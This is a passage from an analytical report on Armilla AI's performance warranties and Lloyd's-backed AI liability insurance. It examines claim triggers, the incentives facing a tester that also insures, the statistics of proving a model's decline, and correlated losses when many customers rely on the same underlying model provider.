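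Armilla still offered the warranty in November 2026, but its published lists of backers differed. The warranty page named only Chaucer and Greenlight Re, while Armilla's *AI Insurance* still included Swiss Re.

### Private AI and SkyHive

Private AI's software finds and removes personal information in documents. Armilla tested it on Private AI's data, outside datasets and Armilla's own data, according to Armilla's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024). Armilla added misspellings and the kinds of errors that scanning software makes. It also compared results for names associated with different demographic groups and found no significant bias. Performance fell in proportion to the damage to the text. Armilla called this exceptional resilience, but a proportional decline can be steep, such as a loss of five points of accuracy for each 1% of text damaged.

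Private AI published a figure, which is rare among Armilla's clients. Graciano (2024), in *Independent Review Certifies Private AI’s PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable*, reported that the model missed less than 1% of personal information "as a percentage of total word" on a test set of 109,000 words. Read literally, this means the missed items were divided by all the words, including the many that aren't personal. One percent of the test set is 1,090 words. If 5% of the text, or 5,450 words, was personal information, a model that missed 1,090 of those words would have missed 20% of the personal information. The true rate may be far lower. Armilla measured recall, the share of personal information the model found, but neither company published it.

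SkyHive, the résumé software company, also had a warranty. Its chief technology officer, Mohan Reddy, said the certification and warranty made the business more attractive to customers and fitted with the priorities of Cornerstone OnDemand, which bought SkyHive in 2024. Private AI's chief executive, Patricia Thaine, called the warranty "a powerful asset in sales cycles". Both testimonials are good evidence that the warranty helped sell software. In them, neither executive mentioned a claim or said which metrics the warranty guaranteed.

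### MKIII and the contractual liability policy

MKIII sells a loan-default prediction model to credit unions and banks. The model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower, and MKIII trained it on more than 5 million loan records. In November, Armilla (2025) announced that it had evaluated the model's performance, fairness and robustness and issued a warranty. If accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla verified, the warranty compensates for verified losses. Armilla published neither the thresholds nor the fairness results.

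Ramakrishnan described the trigger differently to the Financial Times the next month. According to Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, he said the insurance would pay if "excess errors" by the tool led to more defaults than the model predicted, but would not cover defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. Suppose the model predicts 40 defaults among 1,000 loans and 70 occur during a recession. None of the companies has explained how to work out how many of the extra 30 resulted from the model's errors. The two triggers can also give different results. A model may rank borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest and still predict too few defaults overall, so whether it has failed depends on how the contract defines accuracy.

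Armilla's argument that the guarantee removes the need for lengthy pilots is doubtful, because a pilot can show how a model handles a lender's own applicants before much money is at risk, while a warranty pays only after the losses. MKIII's customers may want the insurance for a different reason. Bryan Adler, MKIII's co-founder, said its main value was that lenders could hold less capital against the loans.

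#### How the policy backs the promise

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes MKIII's warranty as insured through "Armilla's CLIP", a contractual liability insurance policy. The vendor promises its customer in a contract that the model will meet a metric. If the model misses it, the vendor owes the customer money, and the policy covers that debt. Without the policy, payment would depend on the vendor's finances, a real concern with a vendor as small as MKIII, which had 11 employees in 2025. Ordinary insurance for technology companies may not cover the debt, because its standard exclusion for contractual liability applies to many performance guarantees, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*.

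In the 2024 sample terms, by contrast, Armilla itself made the promise to the buyer. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has long sold cover for vendors' promises under the name aiSure. In one example from Munich Re's *aiSure™*, the company Barker values luxury goods that lenders accept as collateral. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference, and Munich Re covers those payments.

Munich Re also insures MKIII through aiSure. Its *Case Study*, dated August 2025, describes aiSure as covering MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions by the same loan model, and doesn't mention Armilla. Lucas reports that Munich Re covered the model's errors directly, while Armilla evaluated the software and helped to obtain cover from reinsurers including Greenlight Re. The two arrangements might cover different loans or different parts of the same loss, but no one has publicly explained the split.

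Armilla's policy is probably still in force, but the only evidence comes from Armilla, whose website still featured MKIII in November 2026. When Instnt and MarkIII (2026) announced a partnership that February, they named only Munich Re as the backer of the loan model.

### Whether money at stake makes a tester accurate

A tester that also guarantees a product has a reason to look hard for faults, because it loses money if it passes a bad one. An ordinary auditor gets a fee whether or not the product later fails. Armilla's rival AIUC, which combines standards, audits and insurance, makes a similar argument. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that the financial incentive was the point, with insurance prices that reflect how safe a system is.

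The argument is sound, but it applies only when there is a guarantee. Armilla's accounts of the TELUS and WorkTango assessments mention none, so in those cases it risked its reputation but apparently not a payout. Even with a guarantee, the tester needs to be right only about the guaranteed metric, and it can protect itself by setting an easy threshold. If a model scores 95% and the warranty pays only below 85%, the tester can measure the score carelessly and still be unlikely to pay.

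Armilla also has reasons to be lenient. Vendors usually choose and pay for the test, and they want a seal and a report to show customers. Armilla can sell warranties only if the model passes, and these can bring in more than the assessment. Under the sample terms, a model with ten customers who each pay $200,000 a year would bring in one assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000, but $60,000 to $100,000 a year in premiums.

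How much Armilla would lose from passing a faulty model depends on how much of the risk it keeps. If the same ten customers paid a 4% premium and all had to be paid in full when the model proved faulty, the premiums would total $80,000 and the payouts $2 million. A tester that kept all the risk would profit on average from passing the model only if the chance of failure were below 4%.

Now suppose the tester transfers 90% of the premiums and losses to reinsurers and earns a 20% commission on the transferred premiums. It keeps $8,000 in premiums and $14,400 in commission, and would lose $200,000 if the model failed. It now profits on average whenever the chance of failure is below about 11%, so it could gain from passing models that its reinsurers would want it to reject. If it kept none of the risk, a failure would cause it no direct loss. The 90% and 20% are invented, since Armilla has not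 published its share. But Armilla calls itself a managing general agent, which writes policies on behalf of insurers, and such firms often keep little or none of the risk.

Reinsurers know about this problem. They can inspect Armilla's methods, limit what it may sell, or withdraw if claims are high. Armilla could not offer its warranties without them, so that threat probably makes it more careful than its own share of any loss does. In 2025 Chaucer led a broader liability policy with Armilla, which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as building on their earlier warranty product. This suggests that Chaucer was satisfied with the warranties, but an outsider who doesn't know how many were sold or what was paid in claims can't tell whether the tests were accurate or the warranties were few and hard to claim on.

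## Liability insurance priced from model assessments, 2025 to 2026

Armilla's early warranty paid back, at most, what a customer had spent on a model. In April 2025 Armilla launched a policy for a larger risk, that a business would be sued by someone its AI had harmed. Armilla's assessments, which began as a service for software vendors, now also helped it decide whom to insure and how much to charge.

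### How Armilla became an insurance business

Armilla joined Lloyd's accelerator, the Lloyd's Lab, in 2023 and designed both the warranty and the liability policy there. In an early profile, Lloyd's described it as an AI assurance firm that hoped to become a managing general agent, writing policies on behalf of insurers. In 2024 Armilla became a coverholder, a firm authorized to issue policies for insurers at Lloyd's. Lloyd's now calls it the first coverholder that deals only in AI liability.

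Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder (Chaucer, 2025). It also helped design the liability policy and leads the insurers that back it, which now include AXIS Capital and Convex.

The policy is affirmative cover, meaning it explicitly covers AI failures. Most business insurance does not mention AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises research by the RAND Corporation, which found that this omission makes disputes more likely when a customer claims. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether, and others cover it up to a low limit. A broker at Lockton, which offers Armilla's policies to its clients, told the Financial Times that a $5 million technology policy might pay only $25,000 for AI losses.

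In January, Armilla (2026) raised the maximum payout on one organisation's policy to $25 million. Its headline began "Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M", and some coverage, including a post on the blog Smart Insurance AI (2026), mistook the sum for capital from a funding round. Few customers could claim the full amount, because Armilla also caps cover at $5 million per model, so a company would need five insured models to reach the limit.

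The next month, Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines two policies (Armilla, 2026). Chaucer's policy covers cyberattacks and failures of technology services, with a $10 million cyber limit. Armilla's covers losses caused by the behaviour of AI models without a cyberattack. When an incident involves both, the claim is divided by type of harm under rules agreed in advance. The companies have not published these rules, but if a hacker stole a retailer's customer records and its chatbot also quoted wrong prices, the theft would presumably fall under Chaucer's policy and the pricing losses under Armilla's.

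### From application to policy

A customer applies through a broker. According to Armilla's *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025), a thorough application should cover which AI systems the customer depends on, what kinds of models they use, whether anyone has tested them under real conditions, and what damage they could do.

According to Armilla AI, underwriters then price the risk using a technical evaluation, the customer's governance documents, and data from the AI Risk Hub, Armilla's collection of information on lawsuits, incidents and regulation. Armilla launched the lawsuit database in October 2025 with an analysis of about 200 cases, and said it would combine the data with its model evaluations (Armilla, 2025). Brokers can also use the database.

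The underwriters' decisions are much less visible than their sources.

| Step | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | It informs the price | The tests, the pass marks and who runs them |
| Governance documents | They inform the price | Which documents, and how much they count |
| Risk Hub data | Lawsuits, incidents and regulation | How a lawsuit elsewhere changes a customer's price |
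| Acceptance | Chaucer refuses systems it thinks too likely to break down | The cut-off and the share of applicants refused |
| Price | The three sources above | The formula, premiums and deductibles |
| Limits | Up to $5 million per model and $25 million per customer | How Armilla sets a particular customer's limit |
| Model Metric, a performance measure listed in the policy | One invented example | Whether every policy has one |

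Public filings don't fill these gaps. Armilla sells only through surplus lines brokers, who place insurance with companies that are largely exempt from filing their rates and policy wording with US state regulators. Hinton reports that RAND found no standalone AI policies among the filings of ordinary, state-licensed insurers.

### Whether Armilla tests every model

Armilla appears to examine every system it insures, but its statements don't establish that it tests each one. On its home page in November 2026, Armilla said its underwriters price from "a technical review of each system". That review could mean running a model on hundreds of cases or just reading the customer's own test results. In its January announcement, Armilla went further and promised "independent AI system certification" with each policy, but it did not explain who carries out the certification or whether this happens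 before the underwriters set a price.

Some of Armilla's other material suggests a lighter process. In *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*, Armilla invites governance and testing firms to become partners and says their data can serve as the "ground truth" for a client's insurance. The evidence for some applicants may therefore come from another firm's tests. An undated page for brokers, *Help your clients safely adopt AI*, offers fast quotes and protection within two weeks. Armilla says an assessment can take as little as a week, so this schedule leaves time for a short assessment but probably not a long one.

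The amount of testing Armilla does matters because the company claims that testing is the main thing that sets it apart. The chief executive of Testudo, a rival also backed by Lloyd's, told Ross (2026) that his company can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the customer's business and the supplier of its underlying model.

In September 2026 companies could still buy an Armilla Verified assessment without insurance. Armilla AI offered the assessments to firms that needed to satisfy regulators, investors or customers, and said it used the results directly in its insurance and warranty.

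### What makes the policy pay

When the liability policy launched, it would pay if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla. One wrong answer was not enough to trigger a payout. One example of underperformance was a chatbot that went from giving correct information 95% of the time to 85%.

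A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month with 95% accuracy will give 5,000 wrong answers a month even when it works as expected. Insurers try to avoid paying for losses that are certain to happen, so this rule uses a baseline to separate those losses from ones caused by a real breakdown.

A customer can sue over an expected error as easily as an unexpected one. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. An airline in that position could lose its case and still receive nothing from its insurer, because one invented discount isn't enough to show that the chatbot performed worse than expected.

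In its own launch statement, Armilla (2025) described a broader trigger that included "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". By January 2026 it was calling the policy "all-risks". Such a policy usually covers any loss it doesn't exclude, so a customer wouldn't need to show a fall in accuracy.

Two of the three examples on Armilla's November 2026 home page fit this broader reading. In one, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, customers bring a class action, and the insurance covers the settlement and agreed legal costs above the deductible. This example is close to the Air Canada case but has no condition about performance. In the other, a lender's model misclassifies applicants after its input data changes, and a partner bank claims for its losses. Armilla gives no metric for either system.

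The third example does depend on a measured baseline. A procurement firm's AI agent falls below its Model Metric for order accuracy and places orders with the wrong suppliers. The firm's clients claim their extra costs from the firm, and the policy covers those claims.

A baseline may matter more widely than these examples suggest. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* lists six sample areas of cover and ties five of them to "underperformance" or an "underperforming" system. The home page lists the same six but uses those words for only two. Under the paper's narrower wording, a customer might have to show that its AI did worse than expected. Armilla says its examples are illustrative and that cover depends on the policy it issues, which it has not published.

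In November 2026 the rival insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that pays after an "AI Incident". In *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, Bacudo (2026) reports that this includes inaccurate outputs, actions beyond what the customer authorised, and drift, but doesn't mention a baseline for measuring drift.

### How sample size could decide a claim

Where a policy does use a baseline, the customer and the insurer have to agree that performance has really fallen. Test results vary by chance even when a model hasn't changed, because each test covers only a sample of cases. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two separate tests with *n* cases each, it is:

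√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of right answers in the first and second tests. For Armilla's example of a fall from 95% to 85%, the results are:

| Cases in each test | Standard error | Size of the 10-point fall | Chance of such a fall if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 points | 1.7 standard errors | About 1 in 20 |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 3.4 standard errors | Less than 1 in 2,000 |

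Statisticians often want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. With 50 cases in each test, an insurer could reasonably argue that the fall in Armilla's example was bad luck, but with 200 that argument would be very weak. A smaller fall, from 95% to 92%, would reach two standard errors only with about 540 cases in each test.

The customer can make the second test as large as it likes, but it can enlarge the first only if someone has kept the old version of the model. The two tests also have to use similar cases and the same standard for a right answer. Otherwise, harder questions could lower the score even if the chatbot hasn't become worse.

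A fixed threshold would be simpler, but chance would still decide some claims. Suppose a policy pays when a model scores below 90% on an agreed test of 50 cases. A model with a true accuracy of 92% would score below 90% about one time in five. A well-drafted Model Metric would therefore state the threshold, the number of cases and who grades them.

A chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% gives 15 wrong answers in every 100, five of which would have been expected anyway. Armilla has not explained whether, once the fall is proven, its policy would cover claims over all 15 or only the extra ten.

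### Whether test results can price losses

Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, which barely exist for AI. Ramakrishnan says Armilla can instead study the source of the risk directly. Thaler (2025) reports in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* that he said the company could estimate how likely a model is to fail, and that its test data also showed what losses might follow.

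*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also recommends using evaluation scores to help set insurance prices. It argues that AI changes too fast for past insurance claims to be a good guide, since the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Trout works for Armilla's rival AIUC, though the co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

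A vendor usually knows more about its product's faults than an insurer does, and testing also narrows that gap. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, lists this unequal information as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. The others are high average losses and very large possible losses, which testing does less to address.

The difficulty is that an error rate is only one part of a price. The expected cost of claims is roughly:

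wrong outputs × share that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year and 5% are wrong. If one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, and each claim costs $40,000, the insurer should expect to pay $200,000 a year. If one in 1,000 leads to a claim, it should expect to pay $2 million. An insurer can therefore know the error rate quite precisely from a test and still be unsure of the right price by a factor of ten, because it doesn't know how often wrong answers lead to claims.

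The Risk Hub could help with the other two numbers, but lawsuits are a limited source because they don't show how many similar systems caused no dispute. Many also concern a different kind of risk, so they are of little help in estimating what a retailer's chatbot will cost its insurer. According to Hinton, 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database that RAND examined were about intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models.

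Armilla's more than 500 evaluations are more relevant, but the company has not disclosed how many of those systems it later insured or whether it tracked their subsequent failures. If it had insured 500 systems for a year and one in 100 had led to a claim, it would have only five claims from which to estimate how often claims occur and what they cost. Armilla has published no claims figures for the liability policy, which has been on sale for less than two years.

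Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, is more sceptical of testing. It argues that current evaluation methods were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it, so reinsurers charge for uncertainty instead of the actual risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Much of this criticism concerns standard benchmarks, which Armilla also rejects. Tests built around one product avoid some of the problem, but someone still has to convert their scores into dollar losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) treats that conversion as a research problem and tries to estimate losses using an agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which it works and the number of customers exposed.

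The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is good reason to think insurers can enter a market before they have much data, by keeping limits low and refusing doubtful customers, as Armilla's backers say they do. However, neither precaution means the early prices are accurate.

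#### Updates after the test

An assessment applies to the version of a system that Armilla examined. If a system scored 95% in March and its vendor switched to a new underlying model in June, the insurer's price would be based on a version no longer in use. Armilla and the broker Lockton Re warned in a joint report, quoted by Asia Insurance Review, that AI systems change quickly through model updates and new patterns of use.

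Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require regular evaluations after a policy begins. Armilla says its assessments support "policy adjustments", but it has not said how often it retests the systems it insures or whether customers must report updates to them.

### One failure, many claims

Armilla's insurers could suffer heavy losses even if they price each customer's policy accurately, if those customers all depend on the same few AI companies. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A faulty update from one of them could cause errors at thousands of businesses on the same day.

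Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $5 million loss in a year. It expects one loss a year. If the losses are independent, five or more in the same year should happen only about once in 300 years. If instead all the firms use one underlying model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone, the average is still one loss a year, but in the year the model fails the insurer owes $500 million. Testing the firms one at a time would show the same 1% risk in both cases.

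*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. Armilla's liability policy appeared to cover 30 of the threats. No product publicly covered losses that spread from one model provider across many insurers, which the researchers call the one genuinely new problem in insuring AI. They worked mainly from marketing material and regulatory filings, so their counts reflect advertised coverage rather than what insurers would pay.

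*Ready or Not*, Armilla's February 2026 report with Lockton Re, warned that AI failures could spread across many organisations at once, however well each one managed its own risks. Baiju Devani, Armilla's chief technology officer and a co-author, said in the announcement by Lockton (2026) that AI would eventually cause such events and that insurers' tools for modelling and pricing AI risks still had to develop "at pace". Devani was more cautious than Ramakrishnan, who said Armilla could already price the risk without years of claims data.

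The $5 million cap per model limits what one customer can claim, but Armilla has announced no cap on combined claims from all its customers after a shared failure. The 2024 sample terms for its warranty capped claims at $3 million across all buyers of a model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. That would protect insurers, but a company whose chatbot broke because of its supplier's update would have no cover for a fault it could not prevent or test for in advance. Armilla has not said publicly whether its policy contains such an exclusion.
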